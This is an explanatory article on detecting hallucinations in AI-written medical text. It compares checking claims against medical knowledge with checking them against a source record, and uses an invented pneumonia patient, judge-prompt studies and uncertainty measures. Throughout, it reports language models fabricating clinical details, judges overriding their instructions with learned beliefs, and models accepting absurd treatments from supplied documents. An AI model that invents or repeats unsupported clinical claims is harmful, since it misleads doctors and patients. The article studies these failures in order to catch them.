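# Detecting hallucinations in medical answers: general medical knowledge versus reading a source document

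## Medical claims, source documents and hallucination detectors

Hallucination detection is the search, usually by software, for false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. In medicine, the text may be a chatbot's answer to a patient's question about a drug, or a summary of a hospital record that a doctor will read before deciding what to do next. Large language models write both. These programs learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on them.

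### Answering from memory and summarising a record

A language model writes one small piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates from the text so far how probable each possible next piece is, then picks one of the likelier ones without checking any facts.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether azithromycin, a common antibiotic, is safe for someone with a heart-rhythm problem, and attaches no document. Some chatbots would search the web first. Without a search, the model answers from memory, using only its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) traces many errors to the training text. A model learns statistical correlations from that text rather than facts with a source attached, so the text's gaps and biases can reappear as fluent statements. In the paper's medical example, GPT-3,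 an early model, wrote well-phrased but invented prescriptions when the request contained incomplete clinical information.

When a model summarises a patient's record rather than answering from general medical knowledge, the record is part of its input, so the model can copy or rephrase it. But the model's parameters still influence every word it generates. Because records of pneumonia patients often mention a cough, a summary may mention one even if this patient's record does not.

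*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three settings to describe reading a source document and answering from general knowledge: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. When a model summarizes a news article, the article is the truth, the model sees all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it. When a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the truth is the official record and the model sees none of it. An answer that names Haruki Murakami is wrong because Jon Fosse won, even if the model's parameters made Murakami a probable answer.

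### Claims, sources and one invented patient

A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge true or false, or supported or unsupported. For example, "She is 68" is one claim, while "She is 68 and has diabetes" contains two. Splitting longer text into claims is a separate problem. A source document is the text that a claim is supposed to be based on, such as a clinical note, a transcript of a consultation or the abstract of a research paper. A hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported by its source document. A detector is a program, usually a language model, that labels claims or whole texts as hallucinated or not.

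A detector can run a knowledge check, which tests a claim against general medical knowledge without a supplied document, or a source check, which tests only whether a given document supports the claim.

Medical writers often use "hallucination" more narrowly. Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, define it as incorrect information from an AI system that looks plausible and fits its context. They separate it from errors, which are inaccuracies in clinical texts such as patient records, and from misinformation, which can spread widely among the public. The categories overlap because a model that drafts a clinical note can put a false detail into the record, where it may misguide treatment, and a model that writes patient leaflets can imply that a treatment is safe for everyone. Of the 55 studies they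 reviewed, 27 dealt with misinformation, 15 with hallucination and 13 with errors.

The following note is invented. No real patient stands behind it.

> We admitted a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes for pneumonia. She received ceftriaxone for five days. We stopped metformin on admission because of kidney injury. We chose azithromycin because it does not affect the QT interval.

Ceftriaxone and azithromycin are antibiotics, and metformin is a diabetes drug. The QT interval is a measure of heart rhythm that doctors read from an electrocardiogram, and an overly long interval makes dangerous rhythms more likely. The last sentence of the note is wrong because azithromycin can lengthen the QT interval. If a doctor wrote that sentence, Sun and colleagues would classify it as an error. If a model repeats it in a summary, the summary is faithful to the note but wrong about the pharmacology.

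### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

The usual way to sort a summary's mistakes is by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In a summary of the invented note, one example would be the claim that the woman continued her metformin in hospital. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. "She has high blood pressure" would be one, because the note doesn't mention her blood pressure.

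The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from research on summarising news. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, while extrinsic ones do not use the document at all. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the wording that most later work follows. Its example is an article that says the Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019. Changing the date to 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a sentence about COVID-19 vaccine trials in China is an extrinsic one. The survey also notes that extrinsic content may be a correct fact from elsewhere, but most researchers treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source.

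Definitions of extrinsic hallucination differ. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as text that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the input and that is also inconsistent with the training data. Under that definition, a textbook fact about diabetes that a summary adds but the source note never mentions would probably not count.

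Definitions disagree more about whether a claim is a hallucination when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The formal definition that Liu and colleagues propose labels each claim true, false or unknown, and counts a text as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. Claims that nobody can evaluate are unknown and do not automatically count as hallucinations. The added "high blood pressure" therefore makes the summary hallucinated under the 2020 definition but may not under this one. For a patient record, the stricter 2020 definition seems safer, because a diagnosis with no basis in the source can lead to a prescription, and the next doctor has no way to tell it from a real one. "Unsupported claim" here therefore means a claim that the source either contradicts or does not contain. It is still worth checking whether a study's reported hallucination rate includes claims that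 are merely absent from the source.

### What a detector can be

One kind of detector is a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, a relation called entailment. The model takes a passage of the note and a claim, and returns a score for how well the passage supports the claim. "We stopped metformin on admission" should score high for "metformin was on hold in hospital" and low for "she continued metformin". A second kind is a large language model used as a judge, which receives written instructions, the claim and often the source, and returns a verdict or a rating. A third kind measures the answering model's own uncertainty, either by using the probabilities the model assigned to its words as it wrote them, or by putting the same question to it ten times and checking how far the answers differ in meaning. If six answers say that azithromycin affects the QT interval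 and four say that it does not, some of them are wrong.

In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) list more types than these, including programs that use a model's internal activity while it writes. They also describe the trade-offs of each approach. A judge needs only text, so it works on any company's model, but every check requires another call to a large model. Methods that use probabilities or internal activity need access that the owner of a closed model may not give. Repeated questioning needs no such access, but agreement between answers is only an indirect sign that they are right. This matters in medicine because a model that learned a common misconception about a drug can repeat it in every answer, and the detector will miss the error.

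The approaches also differ in what they check a claim against. An entailment model needs a document. A judge can use a document, but without one it relies on its own parameters, much as the answering model did. A measure of uncertainty does not compare the claim with any evidence.

### Precision, recall, F1 and macro-F1

In a hypothetical example, doctors compare 100 claims from AI-written summaries with the records and find that 20 are unsupported. A detector flags 25 of the same claims, 15 of them correctly.

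| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The five claims it misses stay in the summaries, and somebody has to look up the ten false alarms.

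F1 combines the two numbers into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two values. A detector that flags all 100 claims has perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unsupported claims with the F1 for supported claims. The detector let 75 claims pass and was right about 70, so its precision on supported claims is 0.93. It passed 70 of the 80 supported claims, so its recall is 0.875. The F1 for supported claims is then 0.90, and averaging it with the 0.67 for unsupported claims gives a macro-F1 of roughly 0.785. Many studies prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, because accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when most claims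 are supported. A program that never flags anything would be right on 80 of these 100 claims, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

Each of these scores depends on the claims being checked as well as on the detector. Suppose the same detector is used at a hospital whose summaries contain 20 unsupported claims in every 1,000. It still catches three-quarters of the unsupported claims, which is now 15, and still raises a false alarm on one supported claim in eight. With 980 supported claims, that produces about 122 false alarms, so precision drops from 0.60 to 0.11.

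Belikova and Rykov argue more generally that a score reflects both the detector and the test used. It also depends on the unit being judged, since some tests require a verdict on a whole answer, others on each claim, and others on the exact words that are wrong. In one illustration, they score a single prediction of which words are wrong against reference labels drawn by character, word, entity and sentence, and the scores range from 0.27 to 1.00.

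### How widely people use AI for health questions and clinical notes

Many people already use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed from June 22 to 28, 2026, use them for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and the chatbot will often answer these questions from memory. One in five use them to understand lab results, and may well paste in a document.

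*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on November 12 that more than half of US physicians in a new survey use AI daily. The survey comes from Doximity, an online professional network for doctors that offers its own AI tools. The figure covers every kind of use, including searches of the medical literature.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from January 15 to February 2, 1,342 physicians answered the question about what they use AI for in their practice. Thirty percent use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share who use it to generate chart summaries is also 28%, up from 12% in 2024.

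## True in medicine versus supported by the document

A statement in a summary can be true even if it isn't in the patient's record, and the record itself can contain false statements. A knowledge check can therefore miss errors that a source check would catch, and vice versa.

### Four claims about one patient

Suppose a model summarises the invented note about the woman with pneumonia, and the summary contains these claims:

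| Claim in the summary | Is it true? | Does the note support it? | Knowledge check | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She received ceftriaxone for five days. | Yes | Yes | Cannot tell | Passes it |
| Metformin is a usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. | Yes | No, the note doesn't mention this | Passes it | Flags it |
| Azithromycin does not affect the QT interval. | No | Yes | Flags it | Passes it |
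| She is taking metformin. | No | No, her doctors stopped it | Probably passes it | Flags it |

A pharmacology textbook can settle whether metformin is a usual first drug and whether azithromycin affects the QT interval. It can't settle how long this woman received ceftriaxone. The most a knowledge check can do with that claim is confirm that five days is a normal course for pneumonia. Seven days would be normal too, so a summary with the wrong number would pass just as easily. (The "yes" in the table also assumes that the doctor wrote down the right number. A record is usually the best evidence of what happened to a patient, but it isn't infallible.)

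The claim that she is taking metformin is probably the most dangerous one for a knowledge check to miss. Many people with type 2 diabetes take the drug, so the claim looks plausible, but her doctors stopped it because of kidney injury. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and when they work badly the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a life-threatening excess of acid in the blood. A doctor who relied on the summary might keep prescribing it.

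It is dangerous to check the azithromycin claim only against the source. The claim matches the note, so it passes, and the next doctor may give azithromycin to a patient whose QT interval is already too long. A more faithful summariser would not help, because the mistake is in the note.

The textbook claim about metformin does less harm. When a source check flags it, someone spends a minute confirming that it is correct, and a reader who never sees the flag learns nothing false. But the claim doesn't belong in a summary of one patient's stay, where a hurried reader could take it as a hint to restart the drug.

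In *CuraView*, a system for finding errors in discharge summaries, Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026) give more examples of errors that a reader can catch only by checking the patient's record. "Aspirin 81 mg" becomes "aspirin 325 mg", or "no history of diabetes" becomes "history of diabetes". Each altered version is medically ordinary. Ye and colleagues argue that such errors could cause drug toxicity or distort a patient's risk assessment, though they don't measure how often this happens. They cite a study of clinical summaries by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences, marked 1.47% as hallucinated, and rated 44% of those as critical.

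### Combining the two checks

A hospital could run both checks, but it would need a rule for combining the verdicts, and researchers have chosen opposite rules. Under the judging instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), an answer passes only if every relevant claim is both grounded in the input and medically sound. By that rule, all of the four claims above except the ceftriaxone claim are hallucinations. *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025), a large dataset for training and testing detectors, counts a statement as factual if either the context or established medical knowledge verifies it. Read literally, that rule flags only the claim that she is taking metformin. The hallucination rate for the same four sentences is therefore 75% under the first rule and 25% under the second.

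*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, gives the judge a more lenient instruction. The judge must look for invented patient history, findings and medications, but it should not automatically count general clinical knowledge or reasonable recommendations missing from the scenario as hallucinations. The textbook claim about metformin would presumably pass. This leniency makes sense for a coach, whose job is to give advice.

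The verdicts on truth and support can also be kept separate, as in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026). The paper's example of a false claim is that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes, and its example of an unsupported claim is a history of heart failure that the source does not contain. Keeping the verdicts separate seems most informative, because a doctor needs to know whether to correct the summary or the record.

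Jang and colleagues score truth in explanations of exam answers and support in answers about patients' discharge notes. Because they don't apply both scores to the same claims, their results can't show how often a claim is supported but false. When GPT-5.4-mini explained its exam answers on its own, the judge counted 15.3% of its claims as factual hallucinations. Only 4.2% of claims contradicted a reference, while 11.0% were claims that neither the supplied explanation nor a collection of medical texts could confirm or refute. On the discharge notes, Jang and colleagues count only contradictions, although their definition of an unfaithful claim also includes things the source omits, so adding a diagnosis of high blood pressure that the note doesn't mention would not raise the reported rate.

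### Reading a note takes medical knowledge

Checking a claim against real notes often takes medical knowledge, although the table above makes it look like a matter of reading alone. Reading is enough for the ceftriaxone claim because its wording nearly matches the source.

Lamarche and colleagues give an example from MedNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from clinical notes. The source sentence describes a 71-year-old woman with known aortic stenosis, and the claim is that the patient has normal cardiac function. The two sentences share almost no words, and the source doesn't describe how well her heart works. To see a conflict, a reader has to know that aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A detector without that knowledge might label the claim as not addressed by the source.

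Even a reader with the medical knowledge could hesitate, because the verdict also depends on how strictly they read the words. The heart of someone with mild aortic stenosis can pump normally for years, so a cardiologist who took "cardiac function" to mean pumping strength might call the claim possible rather than false.

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) describes MedNLI, a dataset designed to include inferences that rely on medical knowledge as well as the source text. Clinicians were shown sentences from the medical-history sections of de-identified hospital notes. For each one, a clinician wrote a sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They were told to use the source sentence, their medical knowledge and common sense. Given "Patient has type II diabetes", for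 instance, it is definitely true that the patient has a chronic condition, it might be true that the patient has hypertension, and it is definitely false that the patient has normal insulin levels without medication. Four clinicians produced 14,049 sentence pairs this way in six weeks.

Many pairs of source text and claim are impossible to label without medical training. For example, raised ALT and AST, two liver enzymes in the blood, support the claim that a patient has abnormal liver function tests. A1c measures average blood sugar, and a value of 13.3% contradicts the claim that a patient keeps strict control of glucose.

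In a pilot, Romanov and Shivade had two radiologists label 552 of each other's pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Most disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One radiologist would accept what generally holds, while the other thought of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. Even specialists reading single sentences disagreed about when an inference is certain enough to count as support.

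### Should a checker accept clinical inference?

Romanov and Shivade told their readers to use medical knowledge, but Piya and Beheshti (2026) prohibit it in *AgenticSum*, a system that drafts a clinical summary, looks for unsupported passages and rewrites them. Its judging prompt accepts a statement only if the source document contains it explicitly and unambiguously. Anything that requires inference is "Not Entailed", and the instructions include the line "DO NOT use clinical knowledge, reasoning, or common sense." Plausibility doesn't count either. In the prompt's example, a summary mentions a history of diabetes that isn't in the document, and the judge marks the phrase as a problem.

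Taken at its word, this prompt rejects the claim about abnormal liver function tests, which MedNLI labels as following from the source. Piya and Beheshti have reasons for being so strict. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors rely on a clinical summary as an account of documented facts, and a responsible practitioner has to answer for it.
2. When a record is ambiguous or incomplete, a language model fills gaps with what usually goes together in its training text. The additions sound clinically reasonable.
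3. Plausibility is therefore poor evidence that a statement belongs in the summary, and a judge that draws on the same general knowledge is likely to approve the same additions.
4. So a judge should accept only what the document explicitly states.

In one worked case, the source describes a patient with worsening headaches, a mass in the skull and what is probably an enlarged lymph node, with pathology results pending. The summary gives the patient's age as 10, although the source gives no age. It also describes the lymph node as showing spreading cancer and reports the pending result as a benign tumour. A reader who saw only the summary could easily believe all three claims.

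The case for accepting inference comes from *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an April study from the research group of Augnito, a company with a commercial interest in clinical documentation. It deals with SOAP notes, the standard write-up of a consultation: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The argument goes like this:

1. A doctor who writes up a consultation interprets it. A patient talks about pain "after I eat", and the note has "postprandial pain".
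2. Some of what belongs in the note, above all the working diagnosis, may never come up aloud.
3. A note that leaves this out is incomplete, and an incomplete note can be dangerous too.
4. A judge that flags every such addition inflates the error rate. Developers who then train models to lower that rate will get models that omit diagnoses.
5. So a judge should accept whatever a trained clinician would reasonably infer from the conversation.

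Most of these premises are compatible. Models do add plausible falsehoods, and doctors do write down things that nobody said. If either argument fails, it fails at its last step. Plausibility isn't evidence, as the strict argument holds, but "abnormal liver tests" follows from a record of high liver enzymes. The lenient argument shows that some inferences belong in a note, but "reasonably infer" covers everything from using a synonym to guessing at a disease.

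The two groups also have partly different tasks in mind. When a model summarises a hospital record, doctors have already made and recorded their diagnoses, so the model has little need to add any. A model that turns a conversation into a note may be the first to record the diagnosis. This difference doesn't resolve the dispute, because Piya and Beheshti also test AgenticSum on doctor–patient conversations.

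### The Augnito study

The Augnito researchers took 100 anonymised consultation transcripts from several specialties and had a language model write a SOAP note for each. They then sorted possible claims into five tiers, where the middle tier marks the boundary of acceptable inference. Most of the examples below come from a consultation about burning stomach pain.

| Tier | Claim in the note | Strict judge | Inference-aware judge |
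|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct statement | Penicillin allergy, with a rash | Supported | Supported |
| 2a, paraphrase | Nausea without emesis (the patient reported no vomiting) | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 2b, drug name | Takes lisinopril (the patient used the brand name Zestril) | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 3, inference | Peptic ulcer disease, a diagnosis the doctor never names | Hallucinated | Supported |
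| 4, overreach | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 5, contradiction | Allergy to sulfonamides | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The strict judge's instructions, much like Piya and Beheshti's, were to mark any claim that the conversation didn't directly state. The inference-aware judge first searched the facts from the transcript for the claim, a synonym or a paraphrase. If it found none, it checked whether the claim was a reasonable inference or a standard summary phrase. If the claim was neither, the judge marked it as hallucinated. Some additions were still not allowed, including a drug, dose or test with no equivalent in the facts. The judge could also use reference material, such as SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms) and lists of brand and generic drug names.

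On average, the strict judge flagged 35.2% of the claims in a note and the inference-aware judge flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concludes that the strict judge's extra flags reflect the design of the evaluation rather than real errors.

The gap between the judge's 35.2% and the human readers' 10.4% is good evidence against the strict prompt, at least for notes written from conversations. If a judge flags more than three times as many claims as human readers, most of its flags must be on claims that those readers accept, and readers don't need warnings about facts such as Zestril being a brand name for lisinopril.

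The match between 9.1% and 10.4% is weak evidence for the inference-aware judge, because similar averages don't prove agreement on individual claims. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 claims, and the annotators flag 104 while the judge flags 91. The judge could have found 87.5% of the claims the annotators flagged, or none of them. The study doesn't report how often the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, or how well the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers also changed the instructions and added the reference material at the same time, so there is no way to tell which of the two lowered the rate.

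In the sample consultation, the inference-aware judge passes a plan to consider referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist, although the doctor never mentions a referral. The study's justification is that guidelines recommend one. But the plan section of a note records what this doctor decided, which may differ from what guidelines recommend. The dental coach's judge can accept such a recommendation because the coach is giving advice. In a medical record, the same sentence attributes to the doctor a decision they may not have made, and a colleague may later assume that someone discussed it with the patient.

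The judge also accepts "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient who can walk and has normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs.

The note also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (years of smoking multiplied by packs per day). In the conversation, the patient doesn't give his age and says only that he smoked for about 15 years. Perhaps the age came from his chart. The pack-year figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day. The study's claim-by-claim comparison of the judges omits both the age and the pack-years. It does include the colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy, to show that the lenient judge still catches real fabrications, but neither is in the sample note as printed, and both are easy to catch. The pack-year figure is a more realistic test because it sounds right and is close to something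 the patient said.

Even the ulcer is less clear-cut than the tier suggests. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and starts a drug to protect the stomach. "Possible peptic ulcer" would be a fair reading of that, but the note has "peptic ulcer disease" with no qualifier. Piya and Beheshti call this kind of error "diagnostic certainty inflation". The term is useful because a sound inference can still be worded with too much certainty.

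### Grading support instead of ruling on it

Ye and colleagues grade the evidence for each sentence instead of giving a plain yes or no. E1 means that the patient's record explicitly supports the sentence, E2 that it supports the sentence only indirectly, E3 that it offers too little support, and E4 that it contradicts the sentence. Their example of E2 is a statement that a patient has diabetes when the record shows long-term treatment with metformin but no diabetes diagnosis.

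That inference is usually right, but it will sometimes be wrong because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The strict judge would reject the statement, and the Augnito judge would probably pass it. With an E2 label, the statement stays and the doctor can see that it rests on an inference. That seems better than either verdict, provided the software displays the grade. CuraView counts only E3 and E4 as hallucinations, so someone who looks only at its flags would not know that the diabetes was inferred.

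The grades measure only how well the document supports a claim. In a summary of the invented note, "she is taking metformin" would be E4, and an added diagnosis of high blood pressure would be E3. The azithromycin claim would be E1, the best grade, even though it is wrong.

A sensible policy might therefore treat different kinds of claims differently. Synonyms and drug names can be accepted. An inferred diagnosis can stay if it is worded as an inference. Claims about what a doctor did, found or decided should need explicit support, since medical knowledge can't establish them. None of the studies above tests such a policy.

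### When a judge's training gets in the way of reading

All of this assumes that the judge follows its instructions. A language model has learned a great deal about medicine, and a prompt that forbids it to use that knowledge doesn't remove it. This can spoil a source check in two ways. The judge may pass a claim that it learned is true, even though the document doesn't contain it, as with metformin's usual role in diabetes. It may also reject a claim that the document supports, because the claim conflicts with what it learned, as with azithromycin and the QT interval.

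*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls the tendency to pass familiar claims attestation bias. A model with this bias is more likely to judge that a conclusion follows from a text if its training data probably contained that conclusion, regardless of the text. To detect the bias, the researchers first asked a model whether a statement was true, false or unknown with no text attached, then compared its answer with its judgments of whether various texts supported the statement. They point out that a biased model can look competent if the true statements in a test are also the supported ones. Medical tests would have the same weakness if they contained few claims that are true but unsupported.

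The best recent evidence on judges comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on four sets of general-knowledge and science questions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would now accept a candidate that matched the wrong reference and reject the true one.

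These are some of the accuracies on SciQ, the set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates in this test should be accepted, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower. It must have accepted the true answer, contrary to the reference, more than a quarter of the time, which is the error of accepting a claim because it is true. The more severe problem across the judges was rejecting candidates that matched the replaced reference.

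Lee and colleagues also have good evidence that learned knowledge is the cause. When they took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's and made the judge's answer the reference, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The effect was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, probably because models have learned stable facts more firmly. If that carries over to medicine, a judge should have more trouble with a false statement about pharmacology than with the number of days a patient spent on ceftriaxone, which it has not learned.

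Better instructions helped only somewhat. With GPT-4o on the science questions, a more direct prompt cut the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it reduced the drop when the replacement answer was plausible. These mixed results are a reason to be cautious about prompts like AgenticSum's, which rely on telling the judge to ignore its prior knowledge.

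GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, but this may not mean that newer models have solved the problem. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions from a passage alone, with instructions to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it. When the task was instead to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradictory passage lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The model relied too much on its training in the first task and too much on the passage in the second. Both tasks involved answering questions, though, and judging another model's answer against a short reference may be easier.

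Sun, Bai and Dredze also looked at judging directly, using 50 examples. The average kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the humans. One disagreement involved a passage that recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answering model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That's the right reaction for a patient, but it's a mistake as a source check because the answer agreed with both the passage and the reference.

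Medical evidence on answering models suggests the opposite. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment, both in the question and in the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, producing 809 altered items. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the evidence were sound, even when the treatment was heroin or mustard gas, although they could have chosen "Uncertain". A prompt that encouraged scepticism raised each model's share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. When the treatment was a SIM card, one model supposed that the term might mean some flat, absorbable material.

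A model that accepts a SIM card as a treatment will probably also accept an error about azithromycin in a doctor's note and repeat it in a summary. It is unclear why Mo and colleagues found so much deference to the document when Lee and colleagues found so little. The amount of text may matter. Mo and colleagues supplied whole abstracts or articles that mentioned the false treatment repeatedly, while the judges in Lee and colleagues' study saw a single short reference. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

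Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for judges that check claims against patient records. The existing results come from general-knowledge questions, a single example about a toothache, or models that were answering questions rather than judging claims. A medical test would not be hard to design. Researchers could insert false statements about drugs into notes and see whether judges still recognise that the notes support them. They could also give judges true statements that the notes lack and count how many the judges accept as supported.

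## Checking an answer from general medical knowledge

Without a source document, a detector can have a language model judge the answer using only what it learned in training, repeat the question to the answering model to see whether the reply changes, or examine the numbers that the answering model computes internally.

### Asking for a verdict from memory

The simplest detector is a judge model that sees only the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is hallucinated. A large model will probably flag the false claim that azithromycin does not affect the QT interval, because its training text contains many warnings about the drug. It may have learned almost nothing about a rare interaction between two other drugs, but it will still return a verdict.

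A verdict alone also doesn't show how close the model was to giving the opposite one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and includes two ways to get a score instead. The first is to use the probability that the model assigned to the word "False". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.98 lead to the same verdict, but a hospital might want a pharmacist to check the answer that got 0.55. The second is to ask the model to state its confidence, which works even when the owner of a closed model doesn't share the probabilities. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right. Li and colleagues found that its usefulness as a warning sign varied strongly across tasks and models.

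### Putting the same question ten times

A detector can also measure how unsure the model was when it wrote the answer. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, give the basic formula, which averages over the small pieces of text that the model writes one at a time:

U = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

T is the number of pieces, and each p is the probability the model gave a piece, given the question and everything it had already written. If an answer has four pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.51. If the last probability were 0.9 instead, U would be 0.13.

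However, the 0.2 may reflect a choice of words. A model might write that azithromycin "lengthens" or "prolongs" the QT interval, so each word gets a modest probability even if the model gives the same fact every time.

Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings:

1. Put the question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers can differ.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. "It can lengthen the QT interval" and "it can cause QT prolongation" belong together.
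3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p(c).
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c), where the sum runs over the groups.

For the azithromycin question, ten answers might fall out like this:

| Ten answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All: it can lengthen the interval | 1.0 | 0 |
| Six: it can lengthen it; four: no effect | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Four: it can lengthen it; three: no effect; two: it shortens it; one: nobody knows | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 |
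| All: no effect | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the calculation is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. A developer has to choose the value above which the software warns the user. Counting answers, as here, is the simplest version of the method. The version Li and colleagues test also uses the model's probabilities.

An entropy of 0.67 is a sign that the model may be wrong on this question, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, checks whether the other samples support or contradict a particular answer. In the second row, a "no effect" answer contradicts six of the other nine, while a "can lengthen it" answer contradicts four. The method favours the right answer only if the model is right more often than it is wrong.

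Sampling is also slow. A full comparison of ten answers tests 45 pairs in both directions, which makes 90 tests. Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often takes up most of a detector's running time.

### Reading signals inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A detector with access to these numbers can look for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. One common type, a probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a hidden state from each of a set of labelled answers. The probe can then score a new answer without repeated sampling. Another method, EigenScore, samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states scatter, instead of grouping the answers by meaning.

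Li and colleagues found that access to internal signals raised the best achievable scores but didn't always improve them. None of the 17 datasets is specifically medical, and GPT-4o-mini labeled which answers were hallucinated, so the results may not hold for questions about drugs.

### When every answer is wrong

The last row of the table above has an entropy of zero, the same as the first, even though all ten of its answers are false. Similarly, a model trained mainly on older medical text might advise parents all ten times to keep peanuts away from infants, although guidelines reversed that advice for many infants in the 2010s.

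Zeng and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. They represent the meaning of an answer as a point in space, where u* is the correct answer, u is the answer the model gave and E[u] is the average of the answers it would give:

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the distance from the model's average answer to the truth, and the second is the distance from this particular answer to the average. Suppose a made-up drug has a correct dose of 5 mg, and a model answers 10, 10, 9 and 11 mg. The average is 5 mg too high, but no answer is more than 1 mg from the average. Asking the model repeatedly can reveal only the variation around the average, because measuring the 5 mg error requires knowing the correct dose.

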